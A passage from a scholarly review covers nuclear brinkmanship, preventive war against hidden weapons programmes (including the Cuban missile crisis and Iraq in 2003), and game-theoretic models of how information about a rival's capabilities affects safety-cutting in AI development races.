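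These models leave out military forces. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell 2015) adds a trade-off that leaders have faced in some crises, in which sending more forces improves a state's position but also raises the risk of nuclear war. In the model, the challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. The model also implies that when extra force raises the risk more sharply, large conflicts become less common and small ones more common.

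Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (2025) questions whether danger always favours the defender even in large fights. In his model each state knows the other's payoffs, and the only thing left to chance is whether a conventional war turns nuclear by accident. This risk grows the longer the war lasts, and evenly matched armies fight longer. With one set of invented rates, a war between equals has a 4.8 percent chance of going nuclear, compared with 1.8 percent when one side has a 90 percent chance of winning. A state may therefore use more force than it needs to win, so that the war ends quickly, which is how Schram explains the scale of the Soviet attack on Hungary in 1956.

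Schram also shows that the risk of nuclear war deters the defender. Suppose a defender has an even chance of winning something worth 10 and would lose 100 in a nuclear war. If we ignore the ordinary losses from fighting, the defender will resist when the risk of nuclear war is 3 percent but not when it is 6 percent. A challenger who knows this can take the prize without a fight at the higher risk. Deterrence then fails because the risk is higher, even if neither side misjudges anything.

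### Cuba, October 1962

Kennedy learned on 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He chose a naval blockade, which could not remove the missiles already there but put American warships in the way of Soviet ships and submarines. Meanwhile, American bombers went on their highest alert short of war. Schelling used the crisis to illustrate his theory, and the historian Marc Trachtenberg later tested the theory against the American records. According to Powell, Trachtenberg concluded that leading officials thought nuclear war could come without either side making a calculated decision to start it, accepted some risk of it, and deliberately used that risk to limit what Moscow could do.

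The leaders did lose control of some events. On 27 October, the day an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down another one without Moscow's permission and killed the pilot. Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier that week to bomb the anti-aircraft site if it shot down a plane, but Kennedy decided to wait. That day American destroyers also dropped small practice charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. An officer aboard later said that the captain, who had no contact with Moscow and thought war might have begun, ordered his crew to ready the torpedo before others calmed him. Historians disagree about how close he came to firing it.

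Washington also underestimated the forces an invasion of Cuba would face. About 40,000 Soviet troops were on the island, roughly four times the American estimate, and they had nearly a hundred short-range nuclear warheads that Washington did not know about. Moscow had ordered its commander not to use them without permission. The warheads would still have made an invasion far more dangerous, but they played no part in Kennedy's decision to hold back, because a danger can deter only people who know about it.

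Seibt (2026), in the US Army War College's online journal, suggests that a threat that leaves something to chance might deter China from attacking Taiwan, at a time when it is increasingly unclear whether the United States could or would want to defend the island. Seibt calls this form of deterrence precarious because it depends on what Chinese leaders calculate and assume.

Kennedy and his advisers did not agree on the size of the risk. According to his aide Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy later said he had thought the odds of the Soviet Union going to war were between one in three and even. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, put the risk of nuclear war at perhaps one in a hundred. If Kennedy meant his figure literally, it doesn't fit the formula for resolve well. A state with 10 to gain and 100 to lose would accept a one-in-three risk only if it would lose about 27 by backing down,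 more than a quarter of what it would lose in a nuclear war. Probably no one was making this calculation. The spread of estimates supports Schelling's picture of a slope whose steepness nobody can measure, but it also means that a precise threshold such as 9 percent can't describe how the leaders made their choices.

On 28 October Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles. Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba, and his brother Robert had privately assured the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey. Kennedy and Khrushchev had both grown more anxious to settle as the incidents piled up, as Schelling would expect. The bargain is less like an auction, where one side gets the prize and the other drops out, because both sides made concessions. Zagare (2014), who surveyed game-theoretic explanations of the crisis, judged Schelling's account empirically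 and theoretically inconsistent with the consensus interpretation.

### Control, caution and luck

Some scholars doubt that such threats get their force from the risk of losing control. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a limited conventional threat can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent if it can succeed on the battlefield without crossing the escalation threshold that the threatener wants to respect. It therefore treats the danger of escalation as a drawback of applying pressure, which good options help a state manage. The Cuban missile crisis does not settle the question. The United States had far stronger forces in the Caribbean, and Khrushchev could neither break the blockade nor hold Cuba against an invasion. He had reason to withdraw for fear of losing the island as well as for fear of an accidental nuclear war.

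Leaders may also try to avoid risk altogether. Richard Betts, who studied Cold War nuclear threats, described Schelling's strategy as tending towards maximising risk, and Trachtenberg thought it implied statesmen who were eager to run risks. Few real leaders behave like that. Powell replies that brinkmanship requires no eagerness. A leader may hate every extra step and still take it because backing down looks worse, as Kennedy did with the blockade. In Powell's illustration, a state willing to run a 10 percent risk stops at 1.5 percent. His answer is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, since a leader who stops early and one who hangs on can both fit it. Clearer evidence against the theory would be a dangerous crisis between two states that both knew which of them cared more.

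Schelling wrote that a state which causes a crisis and gets away with it has little reason to think the next one will be safer, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is harmless. There have been too few nuclear crises to show how dangerous they were. If each of four crises had a 5 percent chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all four would be about 81 percent. At 20 percent each, it would still be 41 percent. Betts thought that many people's confidence in deterrence came from the calmer years after the Cuban missile crisis, when the superpowers had already found out how far they could push each other.

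The historical record is also selective. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) lists the choice of cases, selection effects and finding suitable counterfactuals among the difficulties of studying such crises. If Powell is right, a state that knows it would lose a contest of nerve doesn't start one. The crises historians can study would then come mostly from disputes in which the balance of resolve was unclear, because the many occasions when it was clear would have left little trace.

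### Why progress uncertainty is different

In brinkmanship theory, neither government knows how much danger the other will accept or whether events will stay under control, but both know roughly what weapons exist and what a war would do to them. A government unsure about a rival's AI programme may not know what weapons exist now or will exist next year. Schelling and Powell address the risks of retaliation and unintended war, which count against attacking that programme, but not the risk that the rival will develop advanced AI first.

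Schelling thought it could make sense to keep an enemy guessing, but not about one's own motivation, because an enemy can guess that a government with a free choice will avoid disaster. Hiding research results doesn't create a danger outside the hider's control, which a threat that leaves something to chance requires.

In Schelling's examples the threatened party can end the danger by giving way, but a state in a technology race may not be able to. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2026) models a race to AGI in which a disaster would strike both sides whoever caused it. Suppose the first state to deploy has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster in which each side loses 100, and otherwise wins 10. Deploying first is worth 8 - 20, or -12, while waiting as the rival deploys with the same risk is worth -20. If each side would lose 1,000 instead, the values are -192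 and -200, so deploying is still better by 8. The size of the disaster cancels out, so making it worse does not deter deployment. This result assumes that the rival will deploy anyway. If waiting could lead the rival to wait too, fear of the disaster could hold both back.

Uncertainty about a rival's AI progress can deter a government only if it believes the rival may already have something that makes a bold move dangerous, such as AI-built cyber weapons it could use in retaliation. The government would then also be unsure how the rival could respond. But the same uncertainty makes waiting more dangerous. A 20 percent chance that the rival can already retaliate with damage of 100 adds 20 to the expected loss from attacking. A 20 percent chance that the rival will win the race unless attacked, at a loss of 100, adds 20 to the expected loss from waiting. Uncertainty about progress therefore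 restrains the government only if it fears what the rival can do now more than what the rival might be able to do later.

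## Preventive war and hidden weapons programmes, 1995 to 2016

Nuclear proliferation is the closest precedent for doubts about a rival's AI, because a nuclear weapon takes years to build and the builders usually hide the work. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. The first was a failed British commando raid on a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway in 1942. Other governments considered an attack but held back. The Kennedy administration, for example, discussed striking China's programme before China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

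From 1995, political scientists and economists built models that help explain when a state attacks a rival's hidden weapons programme, and whether it would attack less often if it could see more of that programme.

### Why states fight when a bargain would be cheaper

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the fact that war destroys things both sides value. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. One has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 50 to that state and 30 to the other. Any split that gives the first state between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than fighting, so if rational leaders go to war, something must have kept them from agreeing on one.

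Fearon argued that only two reasons hold up well. One is that a state may know something about its own strength or resolve that its opponent doesn't, and may gain by misrepresenting it. If a state has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 85 percent, it will accept nothing below 75. Its opponent still believes the figure is 60 percent and offers at most 70. The state could announce the weapon, but a state without one would gain from making the same claim, and proving the claim might help the opponent find a countermeasure.

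The other reason is that states may be unable to commit themselves to a bargain. Suppose two states must divide 100 this year and another 100 next year. The winner of a war now would take both years' 100, and the war would cost each side 20. The stronger state has a 70 percent chance of winning, so war now is worth 0.7 × 200 - 20, or 120, to it. If its rival is about to get a weapon that will cut that chance to 20 percent, a war next year would be worth 0.2 × 100 - 20, or nothing, to the stronger state, and the rival would have no reason to concede anything then. The stronger state therefore does better by fighting now, even if the rival offers it all 100 this year. The rival expects only 40 from war now, so it would promise a generous share of next year's 100, but nobody could hold it to the promise once it had the weapon. If the weapon would cut the stronger state's chance only to 50 percent,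 the rival would have to leave it at least 30 next year, and the two could reach a deal.

Powell (2006) showed that large, rapid shifts in power are also the cause of preemptive attacks and some disputes over strategic territory, such as the Golan Heights.

In the new-weapon example, both states know everything, so better intelligence would not prevent the war. The war comes from the size and speed of the shift. The pessimists need a further argument to show that uncertainty itself leads to preventive war.

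### When a state can arm in secret

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, pointed out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military programmes that states choose to start. If everybody can see that decision, the threat of preventive war deters the weaker state from starting a programme, and nobody fights. If the decision is hidden, the weaker state may hope to present its rival with a finished weapon. The rival knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

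Their model also implies that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely an attack is to hit a state that isn't arming. In a simplified version, suppose the observer loses 20 by attacking and would lose 100 if the rival got the weapon. If the rival armed more than 20 percent of the time, the observer would always attack, and arming would be pointless. If the rival armed less often than that, the observer would never attack, and arming would be safe. In the only equilibrium, the rival arms about 20 percent of the time and the observer sometimes attacks on suspicion, so four out of five attacks hit a state that isn't arming. If better bombers reduced the loss from attacking to 5, the rival would arm only 5 percent of the time, and nineteen out of twenty attacks would be mistaken.

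This is the theory's clearest support for the pessimists, because the war would not happen if the observer could see the rival's programme. But it assumes that the observer wants only to stop the weapon. An observer that would also exploit a rival's weakness gives that rival a reason to arm even when its programme is visible.

### How suspicion grows without evidence

In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Bas and Coe modelled a state that must complete an early stage and then a late one before it has a bomb. Its rival occasionally learns which stage the programme has reached. If the rival learns that the programme is in the late stage, it attacks at once. If it learns that the programme is still in the early stage, it becomes less worried and starts counting the time again from that point.

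Most of the time the rival learns nothing. Suppose the programme has a 10 percent chance each year of completing the early stage, and after that a 20 percent chance each year of completing the late one. By Bas and Coe's formula, the rival should estimate an 8 percent chance that the programme is in the late stage after one year without news, 26 percent after five years and 36 percent after ten. The estimate levels off at 44 percent, because a programme that had been in the late stage for very long would probably have produced a bomb by then. If the late stage is as hard as the early one, or harder, the estimate climbs towards 100 percent instead. Suspicion grows even though the rival neither panics nor assumes the worst. At some point the rival may lose patience and attack, perhaps while the programme is still in the early stage, which Bas and Coe call a mistaken war.

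In the model, better monitoring generally makes the rival more willing to wait, since reassuring news may still arrive, and so makes mistaken wars less likely. But it also detects more programmes that really are in the late stage, and each discovery leads to an attack, so the total number of wars usually rises. For a rival that sees very little and has little patience, better monitoring may instead make war less likely and a bomb more likely, because the rival waits longer after glimpsing the programme in its early stage. Slowing the programme down can backfire in the same way, since a rival that feels less hurried may wait too long.

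Bas and Coe tested their predictions against the history of nuclear programmes. In one test, covering 22 episodes, they counted a programme as "nearing success" if the low end of the American intelligence estimate of the time remaining was four years or less. They found that a programme's progress, and the intelligence estimates of that progress, explain the character and outcome of most confrontations between a state seeking the bomb and a potential attacker, which earlier studies had not found. This evidence suggests that a potential attacker cares much more about how soon a programme will finish than about whether one exists.

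Bas and Coe's evidence is thin in places, because they had no intelligence estimates from any potential attacker except the United States and had to make assumptions about recent cases such as Iran after 2002, for which few records are public. By their own coding, nobody thought Iraq was near a bomb when Israel destroyed its Osirak reactor in 1981, or that Syria was near one when Israel bombed its reactor in 2007. Iran's programme was also at an early stage when Iraq attacked the Bushehr reactor in the 1980s. Estimates of how soon a bomb would be ready cannot explain these strikes. Israeli planners wanted to hit Osirak before it held nuclear fuel, since bombing a running reactor could have spread radioactivity over Baghdad. An attacker may therefore time its strike by the last good opportunity, which can come years before the weapon is ready.

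In later work, Bas and Coe asked when the two sides can make a deal instead. They concluded that most deals come either when a programme is rudimentary or when the rival believes the programme is close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one will turn down an early deal and keep building.

### When doubt protects the weaker state

States can benefit from secrecy even when they know it may cause a war. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori 2008) models two states that have no secrets at the outset, choose how much to arm and then bargain. Suppose the second state expected the first to build 100 missiles and offered terms to match. The first could secretly build 80, save the money and get the same terms. If the second anticipated this and offered less, the first would do better to build 100 and fight. Each state therefore keeps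 its level of arms unpredictable, and sometimes one offers too little and war follows. Meirowitz and Sartori think this helps to explain why states spend so much on secrecy and so often disagree about who is stronger.

In their account, both states' secrecy makes war more likely. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, found conditions in which secrecy does some good. In the paper's model, a great power faces a small state that may or may not have advanced weapons. The great power's leader may be a dove, who never attacks, a hawk, who always attacks, or an opportunist, who attacks only if the small state is unarmed.

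Suppose, for illustration, that half of possible leaders are doves, 40 percent are opportunists and 10 percent are hawks. If inspectors always reveal the truth, an unarmed state faces a 50 percent chance of attack and an armed state a 10 percent chance, so weapons reduce the risk by 40 points. If inspectors never go in, opportunists must guess whether the state is armed, and perhaps half of them attack. The state then faces a 30 percent chance of attack whether or not it has weapons. Weapons would still be useful in a war, but they would no longer deter attack, so the state may decide to save the money. In that case, uncertainty lowers the unarmed state's risk of attack and slows the spread of weapons.

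In the model, an armed state may stay silent about its arsenal because a few small states have leaders who might pass weapons to terrorists. If it displays its weapons, it may look like one of those states and invite the attack it wanted to prevent.

Baliga and Sjöström find that ambiguity makes every kind of leader in the great power better off only when weapons are neither very expensive nor cheap. If they are very expensive, the small state will not build them even under full inspection, so the great power gains nothing from tolerating doubt. If they are cheap, the state will probably build them anyway, and some opportunists would prefer to know. Even between these extremes, ambiguity can hurt the small state, because some opportunists gamble and attack a state that turns out to be armed. A tough demand for inspections encourages the small state to arm, while a conciliatory message reassures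 it only if hawks are rare enough, since hawks have their own reason to sound conciliatory.

Debs and Monteiro expect openness to bring peace, while Baliga and Sjöström find that it can expose weak states to attack. The main reason is that the great power has different motives in the two models. In Debs and Monteiro's model it attacks to stop a state from getting a weapon, so a state that visibly has none is safe. In Baliga and Sjöström's, some leaders would attack *because* the state has none. The models also differ in what is uncertain, which is whether a programme is under way for Debs and Monteiro and whether a weapon already exists for Baliga and Sjöström. Baliga and Sjöström note in their conclusion that a state partway through a programme may be vulnerable, while one that has completed every step may be safe, but they leave that case to future work.

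### Iraq before 2003

Iraq had nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes before the Gulf War of 1991. UN inspectors discovered after the war that Western intelligence agencies had badly underestimated the nuclear programme. Iraq secretly destroyed many of its remaining chemical and biological weapons that summer and kept no records that could prove it. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return until November 2002.

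In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, although the State Department's analysts dissented on the nuclear point. The agencies estimated that Iraq could have a nuclear weapon within several months to a year if it bought or stole the nuclear material abroad, but would probably need until 2007 to 2009 if it had to make its own. By Bas and Coe's four-year rule, Iraq was close to success in the first case and just outside the limit in the second. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003.

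Afterwards the US defence secretary and the head of the CIA commissioned the Iraq Survey Group, which searched from May 2003 to September 2004. Charles Duelfer, who oversaw its final report, describes the work in *The Iraq Survey Group and the Search for WMD*. The group found no militarily significant stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

The group also tried to explain why Saddam Hussein had acted as if he had something to hide. *Regime Strategic Intent*, the part of its report on his aims, reports that he believed chemical weapons had stopped Iranian ground offensives in the war of 1980 to 1988, and that fear of such weapons had kept the American-led coalition from advancing beyond Kuwait in 1991. The group concluded that he deliberately left it unclear whether Iraq still had them. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, said in its coverage of Duelfer's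 testimony that the main aim was to deter Iran. Baliga and Sjöström recount that when Saddam told his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons, he rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt because he thought this would embolden his enemies to attack. He told the FBI agent who questioned him in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran seeing Iraq's weakness than about how Washington would respond if he kept the inspectors out.

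Saddam Hussein had two enemies with opposite reasons to attack. Iran might attack if it thought Iraq was weak, and the United States might attack if it thought Iraq was becoming strong. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, an article in the *Journal of Theoretical Politics*, models a state with two such enemies. In the model, whether ambiguity makes sense for the state depends on how hawkish each enemy is and how accurate its intelligence is. Iran did not attack Iraq again, but there is no evidence that it would have done so if it had known the truth about Iraq's weapons.

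The US government took the ambiguity as a sign of guilt. In February 2003 the US secretary of state played the UN Security Council an intercepted call as evidence of concealment. In it, one Iraqi officer told another to remove the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions. Researchers who later studied captured Iraqi records for the US military concluded that the regime had been trying to clear out remnants of old programmes so that inspectors would find nothing suspicious. Iraq was telling the truth, but a guilty state could have acted the same way, so by then outsiders could not tell an honest clean-up from a cover-up. This is a severe case of Fearon's problem of private information.

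PBS (2004) reported Duelfer's finding that the United States had very few sources inside Iraq. More spies might not have helped, because many senior Iraqi officers were themselves unsure until late 2002 whether Iraq had such weapons. An officer who wrongly believed it did could have passed a lie detector test. *About Those Iraqi WMD*, published by the Middle East Forum, an American advocacy institute, describes scientists who feared for their lives and so always reported that the next wonder weapon was almost ready. It suggests that even Saddam could not be entirely certain of the truth.

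The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who has worked with Iraqi records, disputes that Saddam planned the confusion. She argues that after its early deceptions the regime did try to convince the inspectors that it had disarmed. It failed partly because subordinates feared the consequences of full disclosure, and partly because each late confession made the earlier denials look worse. The Iraq Survey Group relied heavily on interviews with prisoners, including Saddam, who had reasons to describe his conduct as strategy. The two explanations are compatible, since a leader who wanted Iran to keep guessing would have had little reason to make his officials give a full account.

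Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory with Iraq, which fits it well because American leaders expected a quick victory and attacked a state that was not arming. Their theory also says that the threat of war deters arming. Iraq was deterred during the 1990s, though probably more by sanctions and inspections than by that threat. The four years without inspectors resemble the long silence in Bas and Coe's model, in which suspicion rises without new evidence. But inspectors returned in November 2002, and in March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. In Bas and Coe's model, a glimpse of an early-stage programme reassures the rival, but Washington was not reassured because it did not trust the findings.

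Doubt about Iraq's weapons also failed to restrain Washington, though it might have restrained an opportunist in Baliga and Sjöström's model. The administration believed that Iraq already had chemical and biological arms and attacked anyway. It said it feared that Saddam might give them to terrorists, the special case in which revealing weapons invites attack. It may also have wanted to remove him whatever weapons he had. Congress had made his removal a stated aim of American policy in 1998, and if the president was a hawk in the model's sense, no information about the weapons would have changed his decision.

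Full disclosure might not have settled the matter even if the president had been willing to wait. The British Iraq Inquiry quotes the Survey Group's finding that Saddam wanted to end sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his weapons, although the group found no written plan. He could have proved that he had no weapons in 2003, but he had no way to guarantee that he would have none in 2010, so a commitment problem would have remained after disclosure.

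### How information changes the decision to attack

The following example isolates the effect of information from the other factors in the Iraq case. Its numbers are invented, and it comes from none of the models above. An attack always succeeds. As before, it counts as a loss of 20, and a rival's breakthrough counts as a loss of 100, so a government that minimises its average loss attacks when it believes the chance of a breakthrough is above 20 percent. Before it looks for evidence, the government has an initial estimate of that chance, called a prior.

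The government might now get a warning system that raises an alarm in 90 percent of the cases where a breakthrough is near and in 20 percent of the cases where it isn't. With a prior of 10 percent, the system would raise 9 correct alarms and 18 false ones per 100 cases. An alarm would therefore mean a one-in-three chance that the danger is real, which is enough for the government to attack. It would never have attacked without the system, but with it the government would attack in 27 percent of cases, and two thirds of those attacks would be mistaken.

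When the prior probability of danger is 40 percent, the uninformed government always attacks. The same warning system raises 36 correct alarms and 12 false ones in 100 cases. If it raises no alarm, the probability of danger drops to about 8 percent and the government waits. The system therefore cuts attacks from 100 percent of cases to 48 percent.

| What the government can see | Attacks, prior 10% | Share mistaken | Attacks, prior 40% | Share mistaken |
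|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | never | none | always | 60% |
| Weak alarm (catches 60%, false alarms 40%) | never | none | always | 60% |
| Good alarm (catches 90%, false alarms 20%) | 27% | 67% | 48% | 25% |
| Very good alarm (catches 95%, false alarms 5%) | 14% | 32% | 41% | 7% |
| Everything | 10% | none | 40% | none |

The weak alarm changes nothing at either prior, because it never moves the government's belief across the 20 percent line. The less frightened government is most likely to attack when the alarm is just good enough to act on. Its attacks become rarer as the alarm improves beyond that point, but they never return to zero. For the frightened government, every real improvement makes attack less likely.

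The good alarm lowers the government's expected loss in both cases, from 10 to 6.4 at the lower prior and from 20 to 13.6 at the higher one. It helps a rival with no breakthrough in sight only at the higher prior, where the rival's risk of attack falls from certainty to 20 percent. At the lower prior, that risk rises from zero to 20 percent. So a peaceful state might reasonably welcome inspection by a rival that already fears it, and resist inspection by one that doesn't.

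Whether uncertainty makes attack more or less likely therefore depends on how afraid the government was to begin with, how good its monitoring is, and how large a loss it fears, since the feared loss sets the line above which it attacks. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney argued in November 2001 that if there was even a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. In the example, a 1 percent line corresponds to a loss of 2,000. A government with that line and a prior of 10 percent attacks even when the good alarm stays quiet, because silence lowers its belief only to about 1.4 percent. By that reasoning, nothing the inspectors were likely to report from Iraq could have been reassuring enough.

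The example leaves out failure, retaliation and the rival's own choices. After American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, a leaked Defense Intelligence Agency assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed the country's nuclear programme by only months. The Washington Institute described the assessment as low-confidence. If an attack prevented only half of the expected loss and carried a 20 percent chance of retaliation costing 100, the example's threshold for attacking would rise from 20 to 80 percent, and even the good alarm would not lead to an attack at either prior.

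The rival's choices matter most, because they can change the prior. If Debs and Monteiro are right, a rival that knows it is visible will not arm, and the 40 percent in the bottom row of the table would fall towards zero. If the rival believes the observer would attack it for being weak, it will arm as fast as it can, and the figure would rise. A rival can also make the alarm less reliable by hiding better or behaving suspiciously when it has nothing to hide.

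## Models of technology races under different information, 2013 to 2026

In models of preventive war, one state builds a weapon and the other decides whether to attack. In an AI race, both states build the technology, and each chooses how much care to take as it competes. Researchers have modelled such races since 2013, and several have asked whether competitors take more care when they can see each other's position.

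The danger in most of these models is an accident rather than a war: the winner deploys a system it has not made safe, perhaps one it cannot control, and the disaster harms both states. A race that openness makes "safer" is therefore one in which states neglect safety less, though they may be just as likely to attack each other.

### When the better performer always wins

Most later models start from *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute issued in 2013 and a journal published in 2016. In its model, each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's performance is its capability minus its safety, so a team with capability 1.5 and safety 0.5 performs at 1. The team with the highest performance always wins. If its safety is 0.5, disaster follows half the time.

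A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 minus *enmity* to a rival, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At an enmity of 0.9, losing to a perfectly careful rival is worth only 0.1, almost as bad as a disaster.

Suppose enmity is 0.9 and two states both know that one of them leads by 0.1. If the leader keeps its safety at 0.5, the laggard can overtake by cutting its own to just under 0.4. That gives the laggard nearly a 40 percent chance of a safe win, which is worth far more than the 0.05 payoff it would get by letting the leader win. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to about 0.11 before the laggard no longer gains by overtaking, and at that level a disaster is 89 percent likely. With a lead of 0.45, the leader could keep its safety at 0.5, and with a lead of 0.9 it would not need to cut at all.

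Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, and about their own. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) showed that the earlier model is the extreme case of a more general one. Their formulas for the extreme case give the following chances of disaster in a race between two states with an enmity of 0.9. A range of 2 means that each state's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2.

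| Range of capabilities | Neither state knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 2 | 0% | 30% | 38% |
| 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

The first column is the safest in every row. A state that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race or spoil a win it would have had anyway. But a government that runs an AI programme knows something about it, so the realistic choice is between the other two columns.

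States in the middle column can see only their own capability. A weak state assumes it is probably behind and cuts safety, while a strong one can be more careful. With these numbers, a state with capability 0.5 chooses safety of about 0.26, and one with 1.5 chooses about 0.79. Disaster is therefore most likely when both states are weak. In the last column, where states can also see their rival's capability, disaster is most likely when the two are close, whether they are weak or strong. As the range of capabilities widens, the chance that both are weak shrinks faster than the chance that they are close, so openness becomes more dangerous. When the range is narrow, openness makes little difference and may even help slightly.

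### Adding luck

In a real research race the better team sometimes loses. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep capability x, safety s and performance k = x - s, but make the winner partly a matter of chance. If one state's performance is ahead by d, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(-m × d))

The parameter m, called *decisiveness*, sets how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 1, a competitor with a lead of 0.1 wins 52.5 percent of the time, and one with a lead of 0.5 wins 62 percent. At m = 5, the same leads give win rates of 62 and 92 percent. In the limit as m goes to infinity, the better performer always wins, and the model reduces to the older one.

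Decisiveness (m) affects how much a state gains by neglecting safety. It is low when nobody knows which line of research will work, and high when everyone knows what to build and only has to build it faster. The model implies that two states that know they are exactly equal will each choose safety of 2 / (m × enmity), up to the maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.9, both keep full safety as long as m is below about 2.2. At m = 3 their safety falls to 0.74 and the chance of disaster is 26 percent. The chance rises to 56 percent at m = 5 and 78 percent at m = 10.

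What the states learn about each other can therefore make disaster more or less likely, depending on how far apart they turn out to be. If m stays at 5 and the states discover that one of them leads by 1, the leader takes full care and wins 84 percent of the time. The laggard still cuts its safety to about 0.34, but it seldom wins, so disaster strikes in only about one race in ten. If the lead is 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 41 percent.

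Whether disclosure improves safety on average depends on how decisive the race is, represented by m. Emery-Xu and colleagues ran the model with a capability range of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, and found that openness was safer when m was below 6 and more dangerous when it was above. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time. A fall in decisiveness improves safety most in an open race, because a little extra performance matters most to states that know the race is close. They quickly stop cutting corners once it no longer wins many races. A state that sees only its own capability doesn't know whether the race is close. It plans for the whole range of possible rivals, most of whom are well ahead or well behind, so it restores its safety more slowly.

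This is the most useful result in the literature on AI races, though the crossing point of 6 comes from one set of numbers. With a range of 1.44, the penalty for openness disappears again at the extreme, as the second row of the table shows. With a much wider range, the penalty would persist. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness is worse in a fully decisive race only if the range is wide enough.

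They also relax the assumption that only the winner's carelessness matters, since in practice the losing state runs risky tests too. If both states' safety counts equally, each bears the burden of its own care but gets only part of the benefit, so each takes less care. For states that know neither state's capability, with the same range and enmity, the formula gives a drop in safety from 0.8 to 0.44 in a fully decisive race, which raises the chance of disaster from 20 to 56 percent. In the simulations, the danger rose under all three information conditions. A race between AI laboratories probably looks more like this version, since a laboratory that falls behind does not stop training models.

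### How well the history fits

Emery-Xu and colleagues match four historical cases to the model. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret, and no rival raced it. After the Soviet launch of Sputnik showed the United States that it was a close second, President Eisenhower made the neglected American satellite programme a priority. States that know they are far behind the nuclear powers mostly accept the limits of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States built missiles as fast as it could when it wrongly believed that it was well behind in them.

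The missile case is the weakest match. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union went slowly because its leaders knew they were ahead, but the main reason was that its first missile was clumsy. The American build-up shows that a state that thinks it is behind will hurry. But building more missiles is different from cutting safety, so the build-up is weak evidence about whether such a state will cause an accident.

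The atomic bomb is a better example of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when its bombs would be ready. The work became secret, and by 1944 it used 0.4 percent of US economic output. The physicist Edward Teller had worried that the first test might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely and went ahead, though some were still uneasy.

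Fear of a German bomb explains much of this haste, but not all. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention in a note that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. The cause may have been the momentum of a large organisation or the wish to use the bomb against Japan. None of the race models includes a state that cuts corners for reasons unrelated to a rival.

The model's results depend on how decisive the leaders believe the race to be. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that unfounded excitement about rapid AI progress could by itself make a race more dangerous. At the time, they could cite a survey in which experts gave even odds that AI would surpass people at all job tasks by 2060. Emery-Xu and colleagues also expected a race to become more decisive as it neared its end, which would make openness dangerous rather than helpful just when a state most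 wanted to know where its rival stood.

### When the race takes time

In the models described so far, each state chooses its level of safety once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a race in which knowledge accumulates, so the laggard may catch up. In each period, a state can use the technology now or wait and learn to build it safely. Each state knows how much the other has learned.

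Stafford and colleagues' results qualify the claim that close races are more dangerous than lopsided ones. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is hopelessly behind, the laggard doesn't cut corners on safety, and the danger rises when it catches up. But if enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners because it is behind, and the danger falls when it draws level. They compare the laggard to a runner who cheats only when cheating could still win. Learning of a gap therefore makes a laggard more cautious if it has given up or does not much mind losing, but can lead a bitter rival a few months behind to take more risks.

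They also found that better safety research may increase the danger, because a state that would have waited may go ahead once the technology is somewhat safer. Beyond a certain level of safety, further improvement always reduces the danger.

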